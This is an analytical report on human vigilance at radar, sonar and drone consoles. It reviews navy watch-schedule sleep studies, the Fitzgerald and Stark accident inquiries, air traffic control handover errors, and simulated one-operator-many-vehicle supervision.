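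The calculation assumes that injection changes only the operator's willingness to report. If it also keeps the operator attentive, some of the gain comes without extra false contacts. Arrabito and colleagues list injection among the methods that raise sensitivity, but the results they cite, more detections and faster responses, could also come from a more lenient criterion. They report no rate of false contacts. A navy would need that rate before using injection to justify longer spells.

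The computer has a record of which targets are artificial, so it can tell the operator about each one found or missed, but it cannot do this for real contacts. In an experiment by Wiener that Arrabito and colleagues describe, feedback raised detection, but partial feedback led to more false alarms than either full feedback or none. If feedback limited to artificial targets has the same effect, it would add to the false contacts that injection already causes.

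Someone could also fire on an artificial target or report it to another ship, so the crew must be able to remove every one before that happens. North Bay's operators worked with simulated tracks in their live picture, so the method is feasible, but those tracks were added for an experiment. Injection should be off during an attack because artificial targets would take operators' time away from real contacts.

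### Where a half-hour limit is worth its cost

According to Gawron, detection falls most when signals are brief, improbable, weak and simple. Most of these conditions apply to passive sonar on a quiet patrol and to raw radar used to search for a periscope. None of the trials with trained operators tested such a watch with infrequent signals. The case for a half-hour limit on these watches rests on laboratory results, including Mackworth's, and on the slowing at North Bay at night. The limit is a sensible precaution because an operator who misses a submarine may never get another chance to detect it.

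Camera operators probably need a similar limit. In a trial that See describes, 42 working closed-circuit television operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants for four kinds of behaviour, such as picking up a small object. About 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. An operator who loses concentration does not necessarily miss a target, but the sharp rise after 30 minutes is a good reason to relieve someone searching a drone's video for people.

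Operators can reasonably work longer at displays where a computer labels the contacts and each change stays visible. Ninety minutes is a defensible limit for spotting simple changes among about 16 aircraft. If operators must compare aircraft with one another, an hour would be safer, because the students missed three times as many conflicts in the second hour as in the first. Sonar operators with a steady supply of contacts can probably listen for two hours, provided someone shortens the watch when the contacts stop.

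Crews have reason to shorten any of these spells at night, though the North Bay results do not show by how much. A crew too small to give operators equal time on and off could try shorter breaks. In an inspection experiment by Colquhoun that See summarizes, inspectors who took five minutes off after half an hour missed an average of 9.9 defects in the next half-hour, while those who worked straight through missed 44.1. If such breaks helped radar operators as much, seven people could keep six displays manned. But the seventh would take over a different display every five minutes, and no trial has measured how much that person would miss.

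## Field studies of ship watchbills and drone crew shifts

Shorter spells of monitoring cannot make up for lost sleep, and how much sailors sleep at sea depends largely on the watchbill. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have compared watchbills on working warships. They gave sailors wrist sensors that infer sleep from a lack of movement, and tested their alertness with the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). They did not record missed contacts, so the results cannot show whether sailors miss fewer on one watchbill than on another.

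### How a watchbill moves sleep

A watchbill repeats every day if the hours on and off add up to a number that divides evenly into 24. The 3/9 and 6/6 (six hours on, six off) schedules both have a 12-hour cycle, so a sailor stands watch at the same times every day. The cycle is 15 hours for 5/10 (five on, ten off) and 20 hours for 5/15 (five on, fifteen off), so a sailor's watch times change from day to day. The table shows one sailor's watches on each schedule. For 5/10 and 5/15, it uses the watch times of the aircraft carrier USS *Nimitz*, where the watch that began at 22:00 lasted only four hours so that five watches filled the day.

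| Day | 3/9 | 6/6 | 5/10 | 5/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00–03, 12–15 | 00–06, 12–18 | 02–07, 17–22 | 02–07, 22–02 |
| 2 | 00–03, 12–15 | 00–06, 12–18 | 07–12, 22–02 | 17–22 |
| 3 | 00–03, 12–15 | 00–06, 12–18 | 12–17 | 12–17 |
| 4 | 00–03, 12–15 | 00–06, 12–18 | 02–07, 17–22 | 07–12 |

A sailor on 3/9 can go to bed soon after 03:00 every night, but a sailor on 5/10 cannot keep a regular bedtime. In *Sleep Patterns, Mood, Psychomotor Vigilance Performance, and Command Resilience of Watchstanders*, Shattuck, Matsangas and Powley (2015) modelled a typical three-day 5/10 cycle without naps, in which the sailor slept from 22:30 to 06:30, then 02:15 to 08:30, then 19:15 to 01:30. On the first day of the cycle, sailors were typically up from about 01:00 to 23:00, with at most a nap.

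The schedules also need different numbers of people. A ship on 6/6 divides its watchstanders into two sections, and each person is on watch for 12 hours a day. A 5/10 schedule needs three sections, with eight hours each, while 3/9 and 5/15 need four, with six hours each. A sailor who moves from 6/6 to 3/9 stands shorter watches and also half as many hours a day, because the ship has assigned twice as many people to the post. The post also has eight handovers a day instead of four.

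### 3/9 and 6/6 on a destroyer

The Naval Postgraduate School compared these two schedules on the destroyer USS *Jason Dunham* while it operated near the Persian Gulf in late 2012. In *Work and Rest Patterns and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance of Crewmembers*, Shattuck and Matsangas (2014) analysed 11 days of sleep records from 41 sailors on 3/9 and 11 on 6/6. Sailors on 3/9 slept an average of 6.46 hours a day, 34 minutes more than the 5.89 hours averaged by those on 6/6.

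The sailors on 6/6 slept 46 minutes less between watches than those on 3/9. They made up some of the shortfall by napping on watch, mostly between midnight and 06:00. The sensors indicated naps on watch for five of the 11 sailors on 6/6 and ten of the 41 on 3/9, but no sailor had entered one in the activity log. A motion sensor could record someone sitting still at a console as asleep, though Shattuck and Matsangas say they counted only clear cases. If they were right, sleeping on watch threatens detection more directly than anything the PVT measures.

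The benefit of 3/9 was small considering how much less time those sailors spent on watch. They logged about 41 fewer hours of watch a week than the 6/6 group (49 against 90), but only about four more hours of sleep. Personal time took up 12 of the remaining hours, and most of the rest went to maintenance, training, meetings, inspections and administrative duties. A captain who adopts 3/9 and then fills the free hours with other duties may give the crew little extra sleep.

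A sailor's section within the 3/9 schedule mattered as much as the choice of schedule. Sailors who stood watch between midnight and 06:00, and again between noon and 18:00, slept 6.82 hours, while those with the other watches slept 6.24 hours. A watch officer therefore cannot assume that sailors on the night watches are the most short of sleep.

Reaction times were less conclusive. Sailors took a three-minute PVT on their wrist devices before and after watches. Their average reaction time was 323 milliseconds on 3/9 and 372 on 6/6, but the difference was not statistically significant. Not everyone had a device that could run the test. When Shattuck and colleagues later published the same averages, they reported group sizes of 24 and nine.

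Shattuck and Matsangas put more weight on variability, which they reported as significantly greater on 6/6 for 11 of 13 measures. In their table, nine meet the usual threshold and two others fall just short. They linked this variability to the moment-to-moment swings in attention that come with fatigue. But they averaged each sailor's results before the comparison, so the figures show only that sailors on 6/6 differed more from one another, not that each was more erratic. One or two very slow sailors in a group of nine could produce that result.

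All the sailors on 6/6 worked in the Operations Department, while those on 3/9 came from several departments, and the sailors were not randomly assigned to schedules. The study therefore cannot show how much of any difference came from watch length, total work hours, the extra sleep or the job.

### The five-and-dime on an aircraft carrier

In June 2014, the *Nimitz*'s captain asked the school to assess fatigue in his crew. Shattuck and colleagues concentrated on the reactor department, where 77 volunteers were on the 5/10 schedule, which sailors call the "five and dime". These volunteers had reaction times 21.4 percent slower than sailors on 3/9, and 71.5 percent more lapses (very slow responses) and false starts (pressing the button before the signal appears).

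The sailors on 3/9 were 24 destroyer sailors, not members of the *Nimitz* reactor department, and their average scores are identical to those from the *Jason Dunham*. The two studies therefore share a comparison group, and if that group was unusually alert, both results would exaggerate the advantage of 3/9.

The 21.4 percent figure follows from the published averages of 392 and 323 milliseconds. The 71.5 percent figure does not. The increase depends on how slow a response has to be to count as a lapse:

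| Responses counted as lapses | Lapses and false starts on 5/10 | On 3/9 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 ms or slower | 33.4% | 19.0% | 76% |
| 500 ms or slower | 15.0% | 9.5% | 57% |
| 600 ms or slower | 10.9% | 7.3% | 49% |
| 750 ms or slower | 7.6% | 5.7% | 33% |

Only the first of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence is better for a general slowing than for more of the long lapses that would worry a watch officer most. Even the fastest tenth of responses were slower on 5/10.

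Shattuck and colleagues blamed the slowing on the timing of sleep, which moved too fast for the body clock to follow. Neither a lack of sleep nor time on watch explains it, because the reactor sailors slept 6.88 hours a day and the destroyer sailors 6.54, and both groups stood watch for about seven hours a day. The timing explanation is plausible, but other differences between the two crews could have contributed. For example, the reactor department had low morale, and its sailors' mood worsened during the voyage.

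About a third of the reactor sailors also said they had less work than usual, and some thought their superiors had eased the routine because of the study. Their normal sleep may therefore have been worse than the sensors recorded.

### Fixed hours against rotating hours

Following the same people through a change of schedule rules out differences between crews. *Improved Sleep Hygiene and Psychomotor Vigilance Performance Following Crew Shift* (Brown, Matsangas and Shattuck, 2015) followed 28 sailors who worked both 5/10 and a schedule designed to fit the body clock. Their sleep habits and PVT performance were better on the schedule designed to fit the body clock. This is stronger evidence against 5/10 than the comparison between two ships, though a change in the ship's workload could still have affected the result.

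Shattuck and Matsangas describe a similar study by Yokeley, who compared 5/15 with 3/9 in one destroyer crew in 2012. Sailors slept only about eight minutes more on 3/9, a difference that could be due to chance, but their reaction times were more consistent.

In *Sleep and performance in simulated Navy watch schedules*, Skornyakov, Shattuck and colleagues (2017) controlled how long people had for sleep. They kept 15 healthy men in a laboratory for six days on simulated sections of 3/9 and 5/15. The men had an average of 6.5 hours a day for sleep and slept about 5.6, with no significant difference between sections. Their PVT performance worsened from day to day and tended to vary more on 5/15 than on 3/9.

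Both schedules involve six hours of watch a day, so this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of fixed hours. The advantage of 3/9 was only a tendency, and both groups got worse as lost sleep accumulated, so a fixed schedule cannot make up for too little sleep. The men's ratings of their sleepiness did not accurately reflect how impaired they were, so a supervisor should not rely on operators to say when they need relief.

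None of these comparisons isolates the length of the watch:

| Comparison | Length of watch | Daily sleep | Watch times | People and work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 and 6/6, *Jason Dunham* | 3 and 6 hours | 34 minutes more on 3/9 | fixed on both | different sailors and jobs |
| 5/10 on the *Nimitz* and 3/9 on a destroyer | 5 and 3 hours | similar | rotating and fixed | different ships and jobs |
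| 5/15 and 3/9, Yokeley | 5 and 3 hours | similar | rotating and fixed | same crew |
| 5/15 and 3/9, Skornyakov and colleagues | 5 and 3 hours | similar | rotating and fixed | same laboratory |

In each case the sailors on 3/9 had shorter watches, but they also had more sleep or more regular hours, so these studies do not show that the third hour at a console is safer than the sixth. They do support keeping hours fixed and having enough people to share the watch.

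A better test would compare 3/9 with a fixed schedule of six hours on and eighteen off (6/18). Both use four sections and give everyone six hours of watch at the same times each day. They would differ only in whether sailors stood those hours in one watch or two.

### Regular sleep and broken sleep

Some data on that comparison exist, though only for sleep. Guzzetti, Matsangas and colleagues (2025), in *The Sleep Regularity Index*, reanalysed sensor records from 218 sailors on four US warships in June 2017. They measured how consistently each person slept at the same hours. If *p* is the proportion of moments at which someone is in the same state, asleep or awake, as exactly 24 hours earlier, the index is

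$$\text{SRI} = 200p - 100$$

Someone who slept at the same times every day would score 100, and someone who slept 6.6 hours a day at random times would score about 20.

| Schedule | Sailors | Median regularity | Average daily sleep | Median length of a sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day work | 42 | 75 | 7.0 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 3/9 | 70 | 72 | 6.6 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 6/18 | 13 | 70 | 7.0 hours | 4.9 hours |
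| 7/5/5/7 (two sections) | 16 | 66 | 6.8 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 5/15 | 57 | 43 | 6.9 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 5/10 | 9 | 33 | 5.9 hours | 4.0 hours |

Sailors on the 5/15 schedule (five hours on watch, fifteen off) slept about as long as the others but far less regularly. Those on 3/9 slept nearly as regularly as people who worked only by day. A two-section schedule with fixed hours also scored well for regularity, so regular sleep does not require a large crew, although sailors on that schedule stood watch for half of every day.

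The table also shows that 97 percent of sailors on 3/9 split their sleep, and that a typical sleep lasted less than four hours. Two short watches a day interrupt the off-duty time twice. Sailors on 6/18 slept in significantly longer stretches with similar regularity, and their total sleep did not differ reliably. Choosing 3/9 to keep operators fresh at the console may therefore break up their sleep.

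Guzzetti and colleagues did not test whether sailors with more regular sleep performed better, and only 13 sailors worked 6/18. A 3/9 schedule still looks preferable to six hours at the screen for a task as demanding as searching a quiet sonar display, but 6/18 may be better where the work is varied or operators can rotate within the watch.

### The submarine's 18-hour day

Miller, Dyche and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Three Watchstanding Schedules on Submariner Physiology, Performance and Mood*, compared the U.S. submarine force's old routine of six hours on and twelve off with two alternatives that also averaged eight hours of watch a day. One was the traditional maritime schedule of four on and eight off, with watches at midnight and noon. The other put four six-hour watches into the first two days of a three-day cycle and then gave the crew 24 hours off.

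Nine submariners lived on each schedule for eight days in a laboratory without clues to the time of day. They got more good-quality sleep on the compressed schedule than on either of the others. Their body clocks adjusted quickly to the maritime schedule, but they needed recovery sleep afterwards. The results did not support Miller and colleagues' prediction that performance would be worse on the 18-hour day than on the 24-hour schedules.

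That does not show that the 18-hour day is harmless. All nine men tried the schedules in the same order, with the 18-hour day last, so practice at the tests could have hidden a decline. The 18-hour trial also began ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which makes comparisons of mood doubtful. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

Miller and colleagues recommended sea trials of several schedules, including fixed eight-hour watches (8/16). In a later sea trial cited by Guzzetti and colleagues, submariners on 8/16 averaged 6.62 hours of sleep, about the same as on the old schedule. The argument for 8/16, as for 3/9, is therefore that it keeps hours regular.

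The 8/16 schedule protects the body clock by keeping hours regular, but each watch lasts eight hours. If a sonar operator spent the whole watch at one display, detection would decline further than it would on a shorter watch. A submarine on 8/16 therefore has more need to rotate its operators between displays and other duties than one with shorter watches.

### Watchbills and missed signals

Colquhoun and his co-workers did measure detection in trials from 1968 and 1969, which Miller and colleagues summarize. Men stood four-hour watches for 12 days. Twelve stood them at changing times, and 16 always stood them from midnight to 04:00 and from 12:30 to 16:30.

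On the changing watches, the proportion of signals detected varied by 13 percent between the best and worst times of day, and rose and fell with body temperature. False alarms did not change significantly, which suggests that the men's sensitivity fell at the low points, not just their willingness to report. Asking operators to report doubtful contacts would therefore be a poor way to improve detection in the early morning hours.

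In Colquhoun's study, the daily rhythm of detection among men on fixed watches shifted over the first five days to suit their hours. This is the best evidence that fixed hours help with the monitoring itself, but the benefit may depend on unbroken sleep. Kleitman and Jackson, in a study published in 1950, found no such adjustment to the same watches. Colquhoun thought sleep explained the difference. His men slept in one stretch from 04:30 to 11:30, while Kleitman and Jackson's slept from 04:00 to 08:00 and again after the afternoon watch.

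Most sailors on 3/9 split their sleep much as the men who failed to adjust did. If Colquhoun was right, a captain who wants the full benefit of fixed watches has to keep night watchstanders' mornings free of drills, meetings and announcements.

### The U.S. Navy's rules after 2017

The U.S. Navy issued a fatigue policy in 2017 after finding that fatigue had contributed to that year's collisions of the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain*, which killed 17 sailors. Task & Purpose reports that the surface fleet switched in January 2018 to watch rotations based on the body clock. Eighteen months later, officers on the destroyer *Gravely* said the new schedules had made them more effective. Their account is encouraging but not neutral, because they had gained a better routine from the change.

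A magazine article reproduced by the Alaska Veterans Museum reports that the Naval Surface Force Pacific updated its instruction in December 2020 with a Comprehensive Crew Endurance Management Policy. The accompanying handbook set a minimum of 7.5 hours of sleep a day, ideally with at least six hours in one block, or five hours plus a two-hour nap. Sleep periods on the 3/9 watchbill in 2017, typically less than four hours long, would have fallen short of either pattern.

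In a passage quoted by HSToday, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the standard as at least 7.5 hours available for sleep. Sailors on 3/9 aboard the *Jason Dunham* slept for about 90 percent of their time in bed. At that rate, 7.5 hours in bed would give them about 6.7 hours of sleep.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reported a 2020 survey in which an estimated 14 percent of officers had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67 percent had slept five or less. The figures rely on officers' estimates of their own sleep and do not show how long enlisted radar and sonar operators slept. GAO also found that ships had applied the fatigue policy inconsistently and, according to Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still going without adequate rest* (2021), that the new watchbills had not given sailors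 the sleep they needed.

A better watchbill works only if a ship has enough sailors to stand it. GAO reported that the U.S. Navy routinely assigned fewer sailors to ships than its own workload studies showed they needed. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reports that by September 2023 the Navy had carried out four of GAO's eight recommendations, including one on collecting fatigue data in time for officers to use it, but many ships were still understaffed.

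Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023) reported that the Naval Surface Forces command replied that ships had on average 14 more sailors than in summer 2017. Moving one post from 6/6 to 3/9 takes two more qualified people, so the 14 could cover that change at seven posts if all were qualified and had no other duties.

GAO's count dates from 2023, so it cannot show how well ships complied in 2025 or 2026. Guzzetti and colleagues published their study in July 2025, but the sailors they studied were at sea before the new rules existed, so it cannot show this either.

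### Drone crews

Crews of the U.S. Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones face some of the same problems on land. A pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator controls its cameras, usually from a ground station in the United States, while another crew near the runway handles take-off and landing. The aircraft can fly for longer than a crew's shift, so crews hand it over in flight.

The pilot and sensor operator can look at the same video, but they have different jobs. A pilot who is talking on the radio or planning a route is not watching for what the sensor operator has missed. Intelligence analysts elsewhere may also watch the video, and if they can report what they see quickly enough, the arrangement is closer to pooled monitoring.

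Drone crews can go home to sleep, but rotating shifts can still disrupt their body clocks. The Air Force physician Anthony Tvaryanas and his colleagues surveyed Predator crews in the 2000s and found high levels of fatigue. They repeated the survey after the squadron changed its shift system and found no clear improvement. Thompson and colleagues tested Predator crews and found that alertness and performance declined over a shift. Like the ship studies, these studies provide more evidence about tiredness than about how many people or vehicles crews miss on real video.

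Staffing also limits relief for drone crews. GAO reported in 2014 that the Air Force considered ten crews the best number for each continuous patrol and had set a minimum of 8.5. A continuous patrol runs 8,760 hours a year, so each crew would spend about 876 hours at the controls if there were ten crews, or about 1,031 if there were 8.5. The rest of their working time has to cover briefings, training and other duties.

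A squadron with ten crews per patrol would need three or four more sensor operators for each patrol to give its sensor operators a ten-minute break after every half-hour, around the clock, without adding to anyone's hours. This assumes that one relief operator can move between three patrols and understand each video feed within moments of sitting down.

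## Accident and incident records on watch teams and handovers

Accident inquiries cover far fewer nights than the field studies of crews, but they reconstruct what each person on watch saw, said and failed to do as a real danger approached.

### Thirteen watchers on USS *Fitzgerald*

At about 01:30 on 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* and the container ship *ACX Crystal* collided off Japan, killing seven of the destroyer's sailors. The fullest public account is *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Visibility was about ten miles. Thirteen people on the destroyer had some part in tracking nearby ships, six on the bridge and seven in the combat information center (CIC).

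| Person | Watching | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Officer of the deck, in charge of the bridge | bridge radar and windows | saw two ships at 12 miles, 22 minutes before the collision |
| Junior officer of the deck | windows, then large binoculars | saw two ships about ten minutes before, and advised slowing down |
| Surface warfare coordinator, CIC | CIC radar | left for the restroom for 5 to 15 minutes and saw nothing on his return |
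| Surface warfare supervisor, CIC | CIC radar, with heavy clutter | reported no ships to the coordinator |
| Camera operator, CIC | night-vision camera | had seen at least 80 ships during the watch, but this one only when it was very close |

The captain's standing orders required the CIC and the bridge team to cross-check each other on any ship that would pass close by. The CIC had to plot the ship's movement by hand and tell the bridge its course, speed and closest approach, and the bridge team had to calculate the same things independently. The officer of the deck also had to call the captain about any ship due to pass within three miles.

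The officer of the deck got an estimate from the bridge radar, which predicted that the *ACX Crystal* would pass three-quarters of a mile behind the destroyer. She was comfortable with that and moved on to the next ship. She did not call the captain or ask the CIC for its calculation, and the CIC did not offer one. At 01:22 the destroyer changed course by ten degrees, and investigators could not discover why. The NTSB calculated that without the turn, the destroyer would have crossed half a mile ahead of the container ship. A second calculation after the turn might have revealed the danger with about six minutes left.

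Several people in the CIC told investigators that no ship had come close enough to need plotting, but saved images from the ship's navigation system showed many that had. The coordinator and supervisor could have used the same information in the CIC, or switched from their cluttered radar to the one the bridge was using, but they did neither. The coordinator also did not report the clutter, which would have let a technician look at it. The equipment explains why their picture was poor, but not why they kept relying on it. A Defense News reporter who read the Navy's internal investigation also warned against blaming the state of the radars and overlooking the watchstanders.

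Lapses of vigilance probably played a part, mostly in the CIC. The camera operator was so close to falling asleep that his supervisor made him stand. The officer of the deck had been up since 04:00 the previous day with only an hour's nap, and the officer in charge of the CIC had not rested at all. But it is hard to tell whether inattention or clutter caused the coordinator to miss the ship.

The bridge team's officers saw the ships in time, and their main failure was in how they responded. A large turn to starboard or a reduction in speed would have taken the destroyer safely behind the *ACX Crystal*. The officer of the deck rejected both, even though the rules of navigation required her to keep clear. The NTSB recommended better training in those rules. Fatigue may also have impaired her judgement, but a shorter radar watch would not have improved her knowledge of the rules.

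Her junior officer did speak up. Under the pooling formula, that would count as a success because one of two watchers had noticed the danger. But only the officer of the deck could order the ship to slow, so the second watcher was no help once she disagreed. A crew that wants a second watcher to prevent collisions needs a rule for disagreements, such as a compulsory call to the captain.

The ship's second-in-command had kept quiet about his more general distrust of the officer of the deck, but he felt comfortable with the team because the surface warfare coordinator could back her up from the CIC. The coordinator was her backup on the watchbill, but he did not think of this as his job and described his involvement with the bridge as "somewhat limited". The case resembles Sagan's warning that managers take greater risks when they believe they have a backup.

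The *ACX Crystal* also had two people on watch, and the collision required failures by the watches on both ships. Its second officer, who had rested for nine hours before his watch, never had the radar calculate the destroyer's course. Another container ship had done so from 7.3 miles away, even though the *Fitzgerald* had a small radar signature and was not broadcasting its position. The second officer saw the destroyer's light at about three miles, flashed a lamp at it, and turned only about a minute before the collision.

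### A tracked aircraft and an unnoticed turn

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The US Navy (2018) has released its formal investigation with the investigators' opinions removed, but the findings of fact record the events almost minute by minute.

Other US forces had been reporting the aircraft for about an hour, and the captain had told the tactical action officer, who ran the CIC, to watch it closely. From 21:01 a sailor tracked it continuously on radar. At 21:03, with the fighter 43 miles away, a petty officer asked permission to warn it by radio, and the tactical action officer replied, "No, wait". At about 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship. Nobody in the CIC noticed until 21:07, about when it fired the first of two missiles. Both hit the ship at 21:09.

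The crew missed that turn even though they had detected the aircraft and were following it. They expected it to fly past harmlessly, as others had, and were busy collecting data for a routine report. This was a different monitoring failure from that of Mackworth's observers, who missed double jumps. The tactical action officer had been on watch for little more than an hour, and a fresh operator with the same expectation might have missed the turn too.

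The *Stark* had other weaknesses that more watchstanders would not have fixed. A technician responsible for a fire-control radar and the close-in gun went to the toilet at about 20:50, and nobody told the tactical action officer. The technician was still away when the missiles hit. The ship's second-in-command came into the CIC on routine business five minutes before the attack but did not ask what was happening, and he was sitting at the weapons control console when another officer needed it. The lookout saw the missile, but his warning reached only a sailor on the telephone in the CIC, not the officer in charge.

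An automatic tracking system on the Stark was out of order, but equipment was probably not decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that the investigating admiral concluded the ship could have defended itself if the crew had used its combat system properly. It mattered more that the crew was slow to recognize a threat and failed to prepare for one.

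On both ships, someone involved in the watch was away from his console as the danger approached. The *Fitzgerald*'s coordinator was gone for about ten minutes, the length of the breaks that Bergum and Lehr recommended. A crew that schedules such breaks without assigning a trained relief will create the same gap several times a watch.

### Errors after a controller takes over

Handing over a watch carries its own risk, because the new operator has to learn the situation while it is changing. The best data on this come from air traffic control, because US controllers must report operational errors, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

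*En Route Operational Errors* (2008), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that errors have historically been most common early in a controller's time at a position and then tapered off. It cites an earlier review of 45 years of research, which found a relatively high percentage of errors in the first ten minutes. The pattern held across different types of air traffic facility. In US records from 1988 to 1994, nearly half of the errors happened in the first 30 minutes, usually after the controller had returned from a break.

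As with Stager and Hameluck's Canadian figures, short spells could produce that share without any extra risk. If each spell lasts at least *t* minutes and the risk never changes, then

$$\text{expected share of errors in first } t \text{ minutes} = \frac{t}{\text{average length of a spell}}$$

If errors were spread evenly across spells that average an hour, half would fall in the first 30 minutes and 17 percent in the first ten. To show that handovers cause errors, researchers need the number of errors per hour worked at each stage of a spell. A share well above 17 percent in the first ten minutes would be better evidence of a handover problem than the half-hour figure.

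Even a real excess of incidents after handovers could have more than one cause. The new controller may have an incomplete picture of the traffic, or the outgoing controller may have made a mistake that only came to light after they left, making it look like the new controller's error. More thorough briefings would help complete the picture, but catching an earlier mistake would require checking the outgoing controller's last decisions.

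### Briefing, checklist and overlap

Controllers try to reduce the risk with a relief briefing, in which the outgoing controller explains the situation before the new one takes over. EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004), a safety reminder from the European air traffic organization, recommends the checklist REST (restrictions, equipment, situation, traffic). In this order, the new controller learns the fixed limits and working conditions before the aircraft positions, which change fastest. Afterwards the outgoing controller should stay for a few minutes to answer questions.

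*Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* collects further advice from controllers. Two people who share a sector should not hand over at the same time. If a supervisor expects to split a busy sector within ten minutes, the split should happen before the handover, so that the new controller does not learn a traffic picture that is about to change. Colleagues should wait until the handover is complete to pass on their own messages.

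The rule against double handovers is another reason to stagger the spells of paired military watchers, so that one of them always knows what the display has recently shown.

Rotating people between jobs within a watch could be riskier than it looks. *The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)* lists swaps between two controllers of the same sector among the occasions when people exchange too little information. Each may assume the other already knows the situation. A radar operator who swaps with the sailor plotting contacts could make the same assumption. The source also mentions hurried departures, too little overlap, and greetings that turn into conversation, which probably also happen at the end of long watches at sea.

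The advice to brief relieving controllers is sensible, but the evidence that briefings work is weak. *En Route Operational Errors* reports that efforts to improve the relief briefing had not reversed the pattern of errors soon after a controller takes over. A briefing may not be able to replace a few minutes of handling the traffic, or the pattern may partly reflect how long controllers stay on position, which no briefing could change. Errors might also have been more frequent without the improvements.

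EUROCONTROL's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions* states that the vast majority of handovers go smoothly, but gives no count. Even a small failure rate would matter to a crew that rotates often. If one handover in a thousand went wrong, a console staffed around the clock would have about nine flawed handovers a year if it changed hands every hour, and about 26 if it changed hands every 20 minutes. The shorter spells would have to prevent enough missed signals to outweigh the 17 extra flawed handovers, and the harm from those depends on what the incoming operator fails to learn.

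### Moving control from one console to another

Transferring a vehicle from one console to another can change what the vehicle does, whereas taking over a radar display does not change what the ship is doing. In April 2006, a Predator B drone of US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console locked up and he transferred control to the one beside it. The sensor operator had been using a lever on the second console to adjust the camera, and the lever's position cut off the fuel and stopped the engine once that console had control of the aircraft. The checklist required the pilot to match the two consoles' levers before switching, but he had not. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

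The crash shows that a good verbal briefing is not enough if the new console sends different commands. A console that could not take control until its levers matched the old console's would protect the aircraft even when the pilot forgot the checklist. The crash did not follow a handover from a tired watcher to a fresh one, so it does not show that relieving drone operators is dangerous.

A similar problem arose on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* two months after the *Fitzgerald* collision. The crew meant to transfer only engine control to another station on the bridge, but transferred steering as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died. The NTSB identified the procedures for transferring steering and thrust as a safety issue. In both accidents, an operator needed to know which station controlled what, and what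 it would do at the moment of transfer.

### Counting the errors that someone caught

An inquiry usually starts only after every safeguard has failed, so it cannot show how often a second watcher catches what the first missed. Suppose one watcher misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous contacts and a partner catches 45 of them. The other five lead to accidents, and investigators find that both watchers were inattentive each time. Pairing prevented nine-tenths of the accidents, but it would look useless to anyone who studied only those five cases.

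Accident findings also depend on whom investigators can interview. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japanese investigators could not interview the *Fitzgerald*'s crew directly, though they concluded that its team had been concentrating on another vessel. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that the Navy's investigators cross-examined all the participants in the *Stark* incident, while a congressional inquiry interviewed only enlisted sailors. Findings also depend on what witnesses remember. The *Fitzgerald*'s officer of the deck described the ships she had seen, but the US Coast Guard and the NTSB disagreed about which ships they were.

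Routine error reports are more numerous, but their totals depend heavily on people's willingness to report. According to Spence (2011), recorded errors by US controllers rose by 53 percent between 2009 and 2010, and experts could not say whether controllers were making more errors or reporting more of them. The controllers' union, NATCA, attributed increased reporting to three policy changes. AVweb's *Error Reports (And Drama) Up At New York TRACON* describes 19 errors in one month at the radar centre for New York's airports, compared with 24 in the whole previous year, after people began using an anonymous tip line. Union leaders blamed cuts in overtime.

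In 2005, an FAA team sent to New York examined a sample of radar and voice recordings instead of relying on reports alone. A navy could sample its own recordings in the same way and compare the contacts on the display with those the operators reported. This would reveal missed contacts that never led to an accident.

Cases where someone caught a problem have to be found in a different kind of record. *Four Degrees of Separation* (Darby, 2012) describes an FAA study that measured how well controllers contained operational errors and found that containment improved as the errors became more severe. The study covers only some of these catches because it starts once aircraft are too close. It leaves out cases where a colleague points out a conflict in time to prevent the error.

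The Line Operations Safety Audit, a method airlines use, can include those cases. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note the crew's errors, including those that someone corrects before any harm results. Air traffic services have adapted the method as the Normal Operations Safety Survey, in which observers watch controllers at work. An observer in a combat information center could record how often one watcher corrected another, and how long each relief took to notice what had changed. The crew would probably be more careful with an observer present, so the count of errors might be too low, but the record would include the successes that accident reports leave out.

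## Experiments and field trials of one operator supervising many vehicles

The *Fitzgerald* had thirteen people keeping track of nearby ships, whereas in one-to-many control one person supervises several vehicles. Almost all the evidence on how well people can do this comes from simulators, and most of the simulated missions lasted two to four hours.

### What the supervisor does

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a typical simulated mission. The operator supervises an uncrewed boat, a small aeroplane and two helicopters, one of them armed, as they search an area for hidden targets. Software decides which vehicle goes where and regularly proposes a new schedule. The operator can accept or change the schedule but does not steer the vehicles. When a vehicle finds something,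 the operator labels it hostile, unknown or friendly. The vehicles then track it by themselves, but the armed helicopter cannot fire at a hostile target until the operator approves the launch.

Between these decisions the operator watches for anything the software has handled badly. The operator's workload depends on how often the vehicles need help. If each vehicle needs a minute of attention every half-hour, four vehicles would keep the operator busy for eight minutes an hour. A hundred would need 200 minutes of attention an hour, more than one operator can provide. The workload for a hundred vehicles would fall to eight minutes an hour only if each needed help once every twelve and a half hours.

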